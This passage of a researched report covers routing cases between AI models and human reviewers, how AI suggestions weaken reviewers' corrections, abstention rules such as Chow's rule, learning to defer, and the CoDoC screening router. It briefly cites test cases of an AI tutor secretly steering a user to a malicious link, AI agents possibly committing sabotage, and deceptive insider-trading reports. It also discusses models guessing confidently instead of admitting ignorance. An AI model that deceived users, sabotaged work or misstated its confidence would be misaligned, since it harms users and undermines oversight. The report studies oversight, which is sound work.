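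The opposite failure happened when the AI was consistent and wrong. In one task, the raters and the models judged whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or refuse it as unsafe. On 39 unsafe instructions, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times while the raters gave the right one. The router compared how consistent each side was and broke ties in the AI's favor, so it discarded all 39 corrections. Another router, fitted to Gemini's answers, used the AI's answer on every test question, so it missed all 418 corrections people could have made.

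Besides confidence, Shi and colleagues tested written rules as a signal for routing. They gave a language model rules about the kinds of question on which people tend to beat an AI, such as facts that anyone can look up and conversations involving emotional manipulation. The rules came from patterns in the GPT-5-mini study, so this tested whether knowledge of an AI's errors in one setting works in another. On average over eight sets of questions, the router scored 1.1 points below the AI alone, which is no clear difference. It gained 4.6 points on one set of deception questions but lost 6.9 points on the cultural questions. Both the questions and the AI had changed since the researchers found the patterns, and either change could have made the rules out of date.

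### Seeing the AI's answer can spoil a person's judgement

In both 2026 studies, some people worked alone and others had help from a model. One kind of help was a short list of the model's most likely answers, with reasons. The other kind broke the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers the model was confident about. The table divides the results by whether the AI's own answer was right.

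| Help from the AI | People's accuracy when the AI was right | People's accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini's top two answers | 44% alone, 61% with help | 19% alone, 25% with help |
| Smaller questions from GPT-5-mini | 44% alone, 36% with help | 19% alone, 21% with help |
| Sonnet's top three answers | 76% alone, 84% with help | 37% alone, 21% with help |
| Smaller questions from Gemini | 78% alone, 89% with help | 36% alone, 22% with help |

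The GPT-5-mini rows are for individuals on the low-confidence questions, and the others are for groups of three on all questions, so the levels are not comparable between studies, but the changes are still informative. With help from Sonnet or Gemini, people became more accurate where the AI was right and much less accurate where it was wrong. With Sonnet's help, the opportunity fell from 12.7% of all questions to about 7.1%. Overall human accuracy hardly changed (62.5% to 61.7%), so an organization that tracked only the average would not notice that its reviewers caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes.

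Shi and colleagues do not attribute the whole drop to the help. They collected the data for each condition separately and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The models that helped people had no web search, while the models in the comparison could search on two of the eight question sets. On one of those, a fact-finding set, accuracy fell by 26 points when people saw Sonnet's suggestions, some of which were presumably worse than Sonnet's answers with search.

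Still, people tended towards the model's errors. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another answer on its list was right, people who picked from the list chose the right answer only 11% of the time on one set of deception questions, and 16% of the time when judging which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Deference to the model's first choice cannot explain this, because the answers appeared in random order and nobody could see which one ranked first. Perhaps Sonnet's reasons for its first choice were more persuasive, or perhaps the same wrong answers appeal to both people and models.

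Seeing GPT-5-mini's top two answers did not make people less accurate on the questions it got wrong. This may be because their accuracy on those questions was already only 19%. They followed its suggestions 61% of the time even when its answer was wrong. Among the low-confidence questions on which both suggestions were wrong, the majority vote was still right on 18. On another 15, a majority of people working alone had been right, but a majority of those who saw the suggestions were wrong.

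The clearest evidence that an AI's answers can mislead people who would otherwise have been right comes from the bird task in Cabrera and colleagues, who assigned participants at random. One failure region consisted of two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers identified these birds significantly less accurately than people with no AI. People who also saw a warning that the AI confused the two species did significantly better than those who saw its answers alone. Participants could already tell the birds apart, and the warning kept the AI's answers from misleading them. On the other failure region, two species of wren, the warnings made no significant difference.

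In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran experiments with 1,626 people who judged book and beer reviews or answered logic questions with an AI's help. Adding explanations of the AI's answers made people more likely to accept those answers, whether they were right or wrong. The extra right answers and extra mistakes roughly cancelled out, so people did no better than when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

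Breaking a question into parts risks leaving out what matters. In one conversation from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, an AI tutor was secretly trying to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the task of checking this conversation into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, none of which addressed whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With this kind of help, people and the model together got all 17 of the low-confidence deception questions wrong. Shi and colleagues changed the method by requiring the model to explain how each part bore on the overall question. With this help from Gemini, people scored 72% on records of AI agents that might be committing sabotage, which both studies used, compared with 61% alone. But Gemini also scored 72% by itself.

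If people stop making some corrections after seeing an AI's suggestions, a router applied afterwards cannot recover them. Shi and colleagues applied the same routing rule to people's answers with and without Sonnet's suggestions. On questions that Sonnet had got wrong, the combined answers were 7.2 points less accurate with the suggestions. To avoid this, the researchers propose either asking people for their own answer first or showing them search results and other evidence without the model's answer. They tested neither idea, though an earlier fact-checking study had some success with evidence alone.

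### Tasks where people do correct the AI

Some users have a better answer than the AI, and occasionally they need no help to use it. In the satellite task run by Cabrera and colleagues, people working alone were right about 90% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI. Those who saw the AI's answers corrected its errors in the failure regions without being warned, so warnings could add little.

People can improve on an AI's accuracy without being more accurate than it overall. Bansal and colleagues picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the average person, and in every condition people working with the AI did better than either alone. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, the AI was usually much more accurate than people. In one, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time, the AI 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%, so using the AI alone was best. The results from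 matched questions show that people and an AI can do better together when they are about equally accurate, but not how often they are so closely matched at work.

Routing can also succeed. On the fact-finding questions used by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet with web search was right 81.2% of the time and the raters 80.4%. A router that used both Sonnet's and the raters' confidence reached 86.2%, about half the improvement a perfect router would have made. The same kind of router gained only 1.5 points on the cultural questions and nothing on several other sets.

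In some tasks, the direction of a disagreement shows who is likely to be right. Among the household robot instructions that spelled out the objects and actions involved, there were 63 that the raters refused and Sonnet accepted, and on which exactly one side was right. The raters were right on 48 of these (76%). A supervisor who doesn't know the correct answer could therefore side with people whenever they object to something Sonnet would allow. With Gemini, the raters were right in only 20 of 34 such disagreements (59%), so how well this rule works depends on which AI the supervisor is checking.

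The raters judged whether AI assistants' reports about insider trading were deceptive. When Sonnet called a report deceptive and the raters did not, the raters were right 31 times out of 35. In the same situation with Gemini, they were right 21 times out of 25. The raters helped mainly by clearing honest reports that the models had flagged. In the few disagreements about reports that were in fact deceptive, the model was always right. Siding with the raters could therefore still be the wrong policy if missing a deceptive report is much worse than investigating an honest one.

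A third pattern may reflect the test more than human knowledge. The cultural questions listed several possible answers and allowed more than one to be true, but 93% had exactly one true answer. When Sonnet marked more than one answer as true and the raters disagreed with it, the raters were right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times. When Sonnet marked exactly one and they disagreed, Sonnet was right 133 times and the raters 20 times. A check that flagged any response with two or more answers marked true could therefore have found many of the same errors without asking anyone.

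Shi and colleagues found all three patterns by going through the results afterwards and did not test them as routing rules on new questions. Their attempt to reuse patterns from the GPT-5-mini study is a reason for caution. Before relying on such a rule, people would have to test it on new cases with the same AI and the same kind of reviewer.

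## Withholding an answer: reject options

A system that only withholds answers has an easier task than a router, which has to estimate whether the AI or a person is more likely to be right. The withholding system only needs to estimate its own chance of being right, and its designers decide how high that chance must be before it answers.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1, and withholding the answer costs d. If the most probable answer has a probability p of being right, giving it costs 1 − p on average. Withholding costs d whatever the truth turns out to be. The system should therefore withhold when 1 − p is greater than d, which is the same as

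p < 1 − d

This is Chow's rule. If d is 0.1, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. If d is 0.3, 70% is enough. On a yes-or-no question, the more likely answer always has a probability of at least 50%, so a system that follows the rule never withholds when d is 0.5 or more.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 40% of the 200 cases in a failure region. If nothing distinguishes one case from another, p is 0.6 for all of them, and withholding is worthwhile whenever d is below 0.4. Answering all 200 gives a loss of 80, while withholding all 200 gives a loss of 40 if d is 0.2 and 100 if d is 0.5. A score that separates the cases can do better than either. If the AI is right on 70% of one half of the region and 50% of the other, and d is 0.35, answering the first half and withholding the second gives a loss of 30 + 35 = 65, compared with 80 for answering everything and 70 for withholding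 everything.

The rule in this form applies when all mistakes are equally bad. When some are worse than others, the same reasoning gives a separate threshold for each answer. Suppose missing a melanoma carries a loss of 1, an unnecessary biopsy 0.1 and withholding an answer 0.05. Then "benign" is worth giving only if the chance of melanoma is below 5%, and "melanoma" only if it is above 50%. Between 5% and 50%, the system should withhold an answer, even if it is 90% sure the spot is harmless.

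### Risk-coverage curves

Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk too. A graph of one against the other is a risk-coverage curve.

The table extends an example from the first section, in which a system for skin photographs would make 100 errors if it gave an answer for all 1,000. The last three columns show the total penalty for errors and withheld answers at three values of d.

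| Confidence needed to answer | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk | Cost if d = 0.05 | Cost if d = 0.15 | Cost if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.70 | 90% | 62 | 6.9% | 67 | 77 | **92** |
| 0.85 | 80% | 40 | 5% | 50 | **70** | 100 |
| 0.95 | 50% | 10 | 2% | **35** | 85 | 160 |

The best point on the curve depends on d, although the curve does not. In each of the last three columns, the lowest cost (in bold) is at a threshold of 1 − d, as Chow's rule predicts. The rule works here because the scores are calibrated. For example, the 300 photographs that score between 0.85 and 0.95 include 30 errors, so the system is right on 90% of them.

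Many organizations would find it hard to estimate d but can say what error rate they would tolerate. They can then choose a confidence threshold using held-out data, meaning cases with known answers that were not used in training. They calculate the error rate among cases above each possible threshold and choose the lowest threshold that meets the target. If the 1,000 photographs were held-out data and the target was 5%, the threshold would be 0.85.

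The true error rate above that threshold could still be higher than 5%, because 40 errors in 800 answers is compatible with a long-run rate of about 6.5%. A cautious clinic would therefore pick a stricter threshold or test on more cases. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, a clinic would need about 300 answered cases with no errors. If it tries many thresholds on the same data, one may meet the target by luck. Doku describes statistical methods that allow for this by treating each candidate threshold as a separate hypothesis to test.

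### When a higher threshold helps

Raising the threshold stops the system from answering cases that score between the old threshold and the new one. This improves accuracy only if the system was less accurate on those cases than on the ones it still answers, because its old accuracy was a weighted average of the two. If it was more accurate on the removed cases, accuracy falls. Doku calls a band of scores an inversion zone if the system is more accurate on the cases in it than on all the cases above it taken together. Doku proves that accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if there are no inversion zones.

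Doku acknowledges that the condition requires little more than a confidence score that works as it should. The theorem is useful mainly because it suggests a check. Anyone with held-out data can divide the cases into bands by confidence and see whether accuracy rises from band to band. On online advertising data, a score whose weights Doku had chosen by hand failed this check, because customers in the low-confidence band bought more often (9.3%) than those in the medium band (6.9%). After Doku fitted the weights to data instead, purchase rates rose with confidence, from 4.8% to 7.6% to 14.5%.

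A score can pass this check and still be of little use. Doku also tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital stays to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose with each confidence band, from 23% in the lowest to 94% in the highest, and the scores were close to calibrated. But the system was right only 35% of the time overall, so few of its answers were safe to use. At a threshold of 0.6, it was 86% accurate and answered 8% of cases. At 0.8, it was 93% accurate but answered only 3%, so a hospital that needed that accuracy would still need people to handle 9,700 of the stays.

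### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Chow's rule catches cases in which two or more answers are plausible, but it can miss cases unlike anything in the training data, because a typical classifier divides 100% of its probability among the answers it learned to give. If someone shows a skin-lesion classifier a photograph of a burn, and its only possible answers are "benign" and "malignant", it may well give one of them a probability of 99%.

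To detect unfamiliar cases, a system must also measure how far each case lies from the training data and apply a separate threshold to that distance. One common approach is to train several copies of a model from different random starting points and see whether they agree. The copies tend to disagree more where they had fewer training examples. A system may also need to reject an input just because its quality is poor, as when a photograph of an eye is too blurred to grade.

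The reason a system withholds an answer affects what should happen next. If a raised pink spot is ambiguous in a photograph, a second person viewing it may be just as unsure, and a biopsy would help more. If the system withholds because it was trained on few melanomas without pigment, a dermatologist who has seen many may be able to answer from the photograph, and developers can collect more examples for the next version. Users can't tell these situations apart if the screen shows "no assessment" for both.

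### Where confidence thresholds fail

Chow's rule can give the wrong decision when a system is poorly calibrated, because it assumes that p is the true probability. Suppose d is 0.2, so the system should answer only when it is at least 80% likely to be right. If it reports 90% confidence on cases where it is right 75% of the time, it will answer when it should withhold. Setting the threshold on held-out data solves this problem if the system overstates its confidence by a similar amount everywhere, because this method uses actual error rates and needs the scores only to rank the cases.

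A threshold can't remove an error that scores higher than most right answers without rejecting those answers too. In another example from the first section, a skin-lesion system gave 100 photographs the same 90% confidence but was right on only 60% of the lesions without pigment. A threshold of 0.85 accepts all 100 photographs, and one of 0.95 rejects them all. Designers who know that the system is less reliable on lesions without pigment can instead have it withhold an answer on those lesions, whatever the score.

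Withholding the least confident predictions can fail when the data change over time. Doku tested this approach on a system that predicts how many stars people will give to films, measuring confidence by the number of past ratings. For new users, withholding the least confident quarter of predictions reduced the typical error from 1.057 stars to 1.012. When the system learned from early ratings and predicted later ones, the error was 1.027 stars with nothing withheld, 1.021 with a tenth withheld and 1.035 with a quarter withheld. The number of past ratings measures how much data the system had on someone's taste, but not whether that taste had since changed.

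Doku then reset the thresholds using more recent ratings, but this did not help because the scores still put the cases in the wrong order. Scoring cases by how much five copies of the model disagreed did help. When the system withheld the quarter of predictions with the most disagreement, the error fell from 1.024 to 1.001. These differences are a few hundredths of a star, and the evidence of failure over time comes from this one set of ratings.

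In another test on the same ratings, Doku trained a classifier to recognise the predictions that would be furthest off. Given one such prediction and one ordinary one, the classifier picked out the bad one 71% of the time on the data it had learned from, but only about 62% of the time on later data, where large errors were also about three times as common. A description of where an AI fails can go out of date in the same way.

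**Unequal rejection across groups.** A single threshold can treat groups of people very differently. In this invented example, the system answers only when its confidence is high:

| | Patients | Errors if it answers everyone | Patients it answers | Errors among those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 800 | 80 (10%) | 600 (75%) | 12 (2%) |
| Darker skin | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 (50%) | 25 (25%) |
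| Everyone | 1,000 | 120 (12%) | 700 (70%) | 37 (5.3%) |

Overall, the threshold more than halves the error rate. But patients with darker skin go without an answer twice as often as the others, and the answers they get are wrong more often than without the threshold. Within that group, confident answers are wrong more often than doubtful ones. Pooling the two groups hides this inversion zone, so designers have to run Doku's check on each group separately, which requires enough held-out cases from each.

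### Why language models guess

A language model can abstain without a separate threshold by writing "I don't know". Whether it does depends largely on its training. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues attribute models' continued guessing, when they don't know an answer, to the way developers score them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with any chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. One answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The other guesses, gets 6 right and 24 wrong, and scores 76. A developer who tunes models to do well on the benchmark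 will end up with the second. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rate "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains invented facts.

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. A right answer still earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0, but a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence that the benchmark asks for. A model with a probability p of being right can then expect to score

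p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, the model that guesses scores 76 − 72 = 4, and the one that admits ignorance still scores 70.

This is Chow's rule on a different scale. Compared with a right answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1/(1 − t). If we rescale the losses so that a wrong answer loses 1 point, abstaining loses 1 − t, which is Chow's d. Ordinary scoring sets t to 0 and therefore d to 1, so abstaining loses as much as answering wrongly.

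Kalai and colleagues also want benchmarks to state the confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. Without it, a model can't adjust its caution to the benchmark, and no single level of caution is best for every benchmark. They want this scoring in the main benchmarks that developers compete on, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence while many other tests reward guessing. They argue from an analysis of incentives, not from an experiment showing that new scoring changes how a model behaves.

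### Questions that have no good answer

Some experimental evidence supports this. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on 20 datasets containing questions that nobody could properly answer as asked. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and others leave out a necessary fact. One example is how much medicine to give a dog, when the question states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. A model could abstain by saying it didn't know, pointing out the problem or asking for the missing fact.

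Abstention results ranged from almost perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Larger models in the Llama family were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two models trained to reason at length with the models they were built from. When they should have abstained, the reasoning versions did so 24% less often on average, even on mathematics and science questions. Sometimes they expressed doubt while reasoning but then gave a definite answer, and other times they made up the missing fact.

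The researchers tested successive versions of one model, Tülu 3, to see which part of training was responsible. Abstention got worse after the stage that rewards answers a computer can verify as correct. The researchers suggest that rewarding correct answers pushes models towards definite answers, which fits the argument about scoring. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have some internal information about whether a problem can be solved, but often don't abstain when it can't.

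When Kirichenko and colleagues added instructions describing when not to answer, both kinds of model abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstention. The figures are approximate because another language model judged which replies counted as abstaining, and its judgments matched people's on only 88% of a sample. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and o1, are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

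### Measurements from 2026

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its paper *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The score runs from −100 to 100. It rises with right answers, falls with wrong ones and has no penalty for declining to answer, so a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0. The best model in the original paper, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. On the test's leaderboard in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48.

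Much of this improvement could come from knowing more rather than from being more willing to abstain. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description suggests, the model was wrong on about 24% and declined or answered only in part on about 9%. So when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one roughly seven times out of ten. The scoring partly encourages this, because losing one point for each wrong answer makes a guess worthwhile whenever it has a better than 50% chance of being right. A penalty of nine points would raise that threshold to 90%. The same answers would then score 67 − 216 = −149, although a model that knew about the penalty might answer fewer questions.

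The leaderboard also reports how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't have the right one. MiniCPM5-1B has the lowest rate, 1%, but it is a very small model that presumably declines nearly everything it doesn't know. In April 2026, an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%, but a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest wrong-answer rate, at 17%. A buyer who wants a model that abstains well therefore needs to see both figures, just as a risk-coverage curve shows both risk and coverage. These tests measure factual recall, so they don't show whether current models would ask how much the dog weighs.

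Scoring has begun to change in the direction that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Avoiding wrong answers on AA-Omniscience now counts for 5% of Artificial Analysis's main index of model ability. In November, Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the main score in a separate index for models that make decisions, so that it rewards calibrated confidence as well as right answers. Two of that index's tests include an option to decline or say "I don't know", in ten different wordings.

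### Handing the hardest questions to a person

A system outside the model can also apply a threshold to a signal that the model already produces. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) used the length of a model's reasoning, on the theory that models reason for longer when they are unsure. They gave three reasoning models 500 of the hardest questions from a mathematics benchmark and passed the questions with the longest reasoning to a person.

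When Qwen3 skipped 7.5% of the questions, its error rate on the rest fell from about 3% to about 1%. DeepSeek R1's accuracy rose from 94% to 97% when it skipped 20%, and most of the gain came from the first 7.5%. OpenAI's o3 did not improve, and its accuracy fell much less than the other models' as its reasoning got longer. The researchers speculate that this is because of how OpenAI optimized o3's reasoning. A signal that works for one model therefore has to be tested again on each new model.

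Reasoning models are slow, so Zellinger and Thomson also tried putting a faster model in front. It could answer a question, pass it to the reasoning model or send it straight to the person. When the faster model dealt with 60% of the questions itself, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 systems took nearly 40% less time, but average accuracy fell by about five or six percent. The time saved was less than the 60% figure would suggest because the questions left for the reasoning model were harder than average and took longer.

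In all these results, Zellinger and Thomson use an imaginary expert who answers every question instantly and correctly, and they measure accuracy only on the questions that the models keep. Qwen3 made 14 errors on the 500 questions, and about nine of them must have been among the 38 or so that it deferred. It was therefore right on roughly three quarters of the deferred questions, and a person who did worse on them would make the whole system less accurate than Qwen3 alone. The researchers warn that people may find the same questions hard as the model does, and suggest choosing experts by how well they do on difficult questions.

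### The cost of withholding depends on who takes the case

Chow's rule treats d as a fixed number that someone supplies. But if another person takes the case, d is the chance that they get it wrong, plus a penalty for their time and the wait. In the earlier 1,000-case example, the AI is right on 60% of the failure region, the user on 55% and the specialist on 90%. If withheld cases go back to the user, d is at least 0.45. The threshold is 55% or lower, so the AI should answer. If they go to the specialist, and the specialist's time and the patient's wait add another 0.1, d is 0.2. The threshold rises to 80%, so the AI should withhold its answer on the same cases.

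Madras and colleagues pointed out that a single d is rarely right for every case, even with only one specialist. A dermatologist may be excellent at recognising melanomas but no better than the AI at telling rashes apart, so with a fixed d the AI withholds its answer on too many rashes or too few melanomas.

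## Sending a case to someone else: learning to defer

A router that learns to defer uses records of past cases to estimate how likely the expert is to be right on each new one.

### The deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that, if consulting the expert costs nothing and all errors are equally bad, a system makes the fewest errors by deferring whenever the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right:

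P(M = Y | x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | x)

Here x is everything the system can see about the case, Y is the true answer and M is the expert's answer. The left side is the expert's chance of being right on cases that look like this one. The right side is the probability of the most likely answer, which is the AI's chance of being right if its probabilities are accurate.

A confidence threshold uses only the right side. In these invented cases, the threshold is 80%:

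| Case | AI's chance of being right | Expert's chance | Who answers under the threshold | Who answers under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole, dermatologist available | 95% | 93% | AI | AI |
| Spot without pigment, only a general practitioner available | 60% | 55% | General practitioner | AI |
| Spot without pigment, dermatologist available | 60% | 90% | Dermatologist | Dermatologist |
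| Mole on the sole of the foot, dermatologist available | 85% | 97% | AI | Dermatologist |

In the second row, the AI is unsure, so the threshold sends patients to a general practitioner who does worse, which adds five errors per 100 patients. In the fourth row, it keeps cases that the dermatologist would do better on, which adds 12 errors per 100. Moving the threshold can't fix both problems, because the AI's confidence is 60% in both the second and third rows and only the expert differs.

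Consulting an expert usually carries a fee. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) includes this fee in the rule as c: the AI should defer when its expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least c. If an error counts as a loss of 1, sending a spot without pigment to the dermatologist reduces the expected loss by 0.30, so deferring is worthwhile at any fee up to 0.30.

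### Training the AI and the router together

To learn the rule, developers need the information the AI would have had in each past case, the true answer, and the expert's answer. Ordinary training data don't include the expert's answer. The expert doesn't have to state any confidence, because the method learns where the expert does well by comparing the expert's answers with the true ones.

Mozannar and Sontag add a "defer" output to a standard classifier, which scores each possible output and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. A skin lesion classifier would then have three outputs: benign, malignant and defer. The system sends the case to the expert if "defer" has the largest share. Otherwise, it gives the answer with the larger share.

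During training, the system adjusts its scores to reduce a loss. For a case with true answer y and expert answer m, the loss is

L = −log q(y) − 1[m = y] · log q(defer)

where q is an output's share and 1[m = y] equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not.

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier. It applies to every case and is small when the true answer has a large share. The second term applies only to cases the expert got right, and is small when "defer" has a large share. The shares have to add up to 100%, so on these cases a larger share for "defer" lowers the second term but leaves less for the true answer, which raises the first. When the expert was wrong, any share that goes to "defer" is taken from the true answer and raises the loss. Over many similar cases, the share that goes to "defer" depends on how often the expert is right.

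Suppose that 60% of the spots that look a certain way are benign and 40% are malignant, and a dermatologist is right about 90% of them. The average loss is then

−0.6 log q(benign) − 0.4 log q(malignant) − 0.9 log q(defer)

This is lowest when the three shares are in the proportions 0.6 : 0.4 : 0.9, or about 32%, 21% and 47%, so the system defers. If the only expert is a general practitioner who is right 55% of the time, the best shares are about 39%, 26% and 35%, and the system answers "benign". In both cases the largest share matches the deferral rule's choice. Mozannar and Sontag prove that this always holds at the minimum, a property called consistency. The guarantee assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit any pattern. Developers can't train directly on the number of errors, because that number changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no direction in which to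 improve.

Mozannar and Sontag also offer a version that multiplies the first term by an adjustable weight, α, when the expert is right. Setting α below 1 makes the AI concentrate on cases the expert gets wrong.

Training the AI and the router together helps most when the AI can't be good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases, an AI that can only separate answers with a straight line, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. If developers train the AI by itself, they fit one line to both groups, and it probably won't separate the answers in either. If they train the AI with the router, the router can send the larger group to the expert and the AI can fit the smaller one well. But this AI will do badly on the larger group when the expert is away.

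### Routers for an AI that cannot be changed

A hospital that buys an AI usually can't retrain it, and retraining a very large model may cost too much even for its owner. Post-hoc methods leave the AI as it is and learn only the router. The simplest version trains one model to predict when the AI will be right and another to predict when the expert will be, then sends each case to whichever has the higher estimate. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this gives the optimal rule in the ideal case, but object that the AI can't adapt to the expert, as it would need to in the example with two groups.

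Soen and colleagues warn that rules based only on the AI's own confidence can fail when the experts are specialists or when the data change. Their alternative compares how well a case suits each side. In its simplest form, each side gives the case a weight of exp(−L/γ), where L is that side's expected loss and γ is a setting that controls how quickly the weight falls. The ratio of the AI's weight to the expert's is then

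exp(−(L_AI − L_expert)/γ)

The more the expert would reduce the expected loss, the smaller this ratio is, so deferring when it falls below a threshold means deferring when the reduction exceeds a set amount. If γ = 0.5 and that amount is 0.15, the threshold is exp(−0.3), or 0.74. For a spot without pigment, the AI's expected loss is 0.40 and the dermatologist's is 0.10, so the ratio is 0.55 and the case goes to the dermatologist. With a general practitioner, whose expected loss is 0.45, the ratio is 1.11 and the AI answers. A clinic that loses one of its specialists can lower the threshold to send fewer cases without retraining anything.

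### CoDoC, a router for medical images

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical-Workflow), a post-hoc router for medical screening built by researchers at Google and elsewhere. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version of the preprint in 2023. CoDoC uses only the confidence score from an existing AI, not the image itself, to decide whether to use the AI's answer or have clinicians read the image in the usual way, without AI.

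To learn the rule, CoDoC needs a set of past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis, which for cancer comes from a biopsy. It uses these cases to estimate how scores are distributed among patients with and without the disease, separately for those the clinicians flagged and those they cleared. It can then calculate whether the clinicians or the AI would do better at each score, given a setting for how much a missed disease matters compared with a false alarm. CoDoC defers to the clinicians at scores where they would do better. These scores can lie in the middle of the range, with the AI handling both ends.

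The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had a biopsy-confirmed breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two people read each mammogram, and a third opinion may decide the result. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers flagged, and specificity is the share of women without cancer who were cleared.

| Who reads | Sensitivity | Specificity |
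|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with the first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

The last row shows the strongest result. CoDoC found slightly more cancers than double reading, with fewer false positives, and cut clinicians' reading by about two thirds. The abstract gives the fall in false positives as 25%, but the rounded figures in the table (3.9% to 3.1%) give about a fifth.

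Dvijotham and colleagues also say that CoDoC with only the first reader was more accurate than double reading, using 15% of one reader's workload. The table doesn't fully support this. CoDoC's sensitivity in that set-up was 64.4%, compared with 67.6% for double reading, so it would have missed about 13 more of the 414 cancers. Roughly 100 fewer healthy women would have had a false alarm. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a screening programme weighs missed cancers against false alarms. The researchers' statistical tests treated a result as no worse if it was within five percentage points, which is a wide margin when the outcome is a missed cancer.

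CoDoC also improved on both clinicians and AI in American mammography data. In a test on chest X-rays from Bangladesh, it worked with five commercial AI systems to decide which patients should have a laboratory test for tuberculosis. With three of them, it cut false positives by 5–15% at about the same sensitivity. Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no deferral strategy could have produced a significant improvement for the other two.

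CoDoC's results are retrospective. They combine the AI's opinions with those of clinicians who had read the images years earlier in the normal course of work. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical" when it announced the research. CoDoC never sent a case to a clinician, so the figures depend on the assumption that clinicians would read a set of difficult cases just as they read an ordinary mixture.

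### Choosing among several experts

With more than one expert, the router estimates each one's expected loss, adds the fee for consulting them, and picks the expert with the lowest total. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) distinguish two setups. In one, developers train the AI and the router together, as Mozannar and Sontag did. In the other, the AI already exists and joins the list of experts, next to people and any other models. The list can also include the frontline user, who sees the case first, is often cheap to consult, and may know things about the patient that a photograph doesn't show.

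Suppose a nurse photographs patients' skin, and a clinic can use the AI's answer, the nurse's or a specialist's. An error counts as a loss of 1, asking the nurse as a loss of 0.02 and asking the specialist as a loss of 0.15. The clinic would therefore accept about seven specialist consultations to prevent one error. Each cell shows the chance of being right, followed by the expected loss from errors plus the loss from asking.

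| Case | AI (no fee) | Nurse (0.02) | Specialist (0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 95% → **0.05** | 85% → 0.17 | 95% → 0.20 |
| Rash after a new medicine the nurse knows about | 70% → 0.30 | 85% → **0.17** | 92% → 0.23 |
| Spot without pigment | 60% → 0.40 | 55% → 0.47 | 90% → **0.25** |
| Blurred photograph sent from home | 50% → **0.50** | 45% → 0.57 | 60% → 0.55 |

The specialist is the most accurate on the rash but isn't worth the extra 0.13. If the specialist's fee fell below 0.09, the rash would go there instead. If the fee rose above 0.30, the AI would answer even the spots without pigment. On the blurred photograph, the AI is no better than a coin toss, but nobody else is enough better to justify asking them. The clinic would do better to take another photograph, but a router can choose only from its list. A confidence threshold of 80% would have sent away the last three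 cases without indicating who should get them.

A fixed fee applies to each consultation separately, so it doesn't stop the router from sending a specialist more cases than they can see in a day.

### How extra experts can make a system worse

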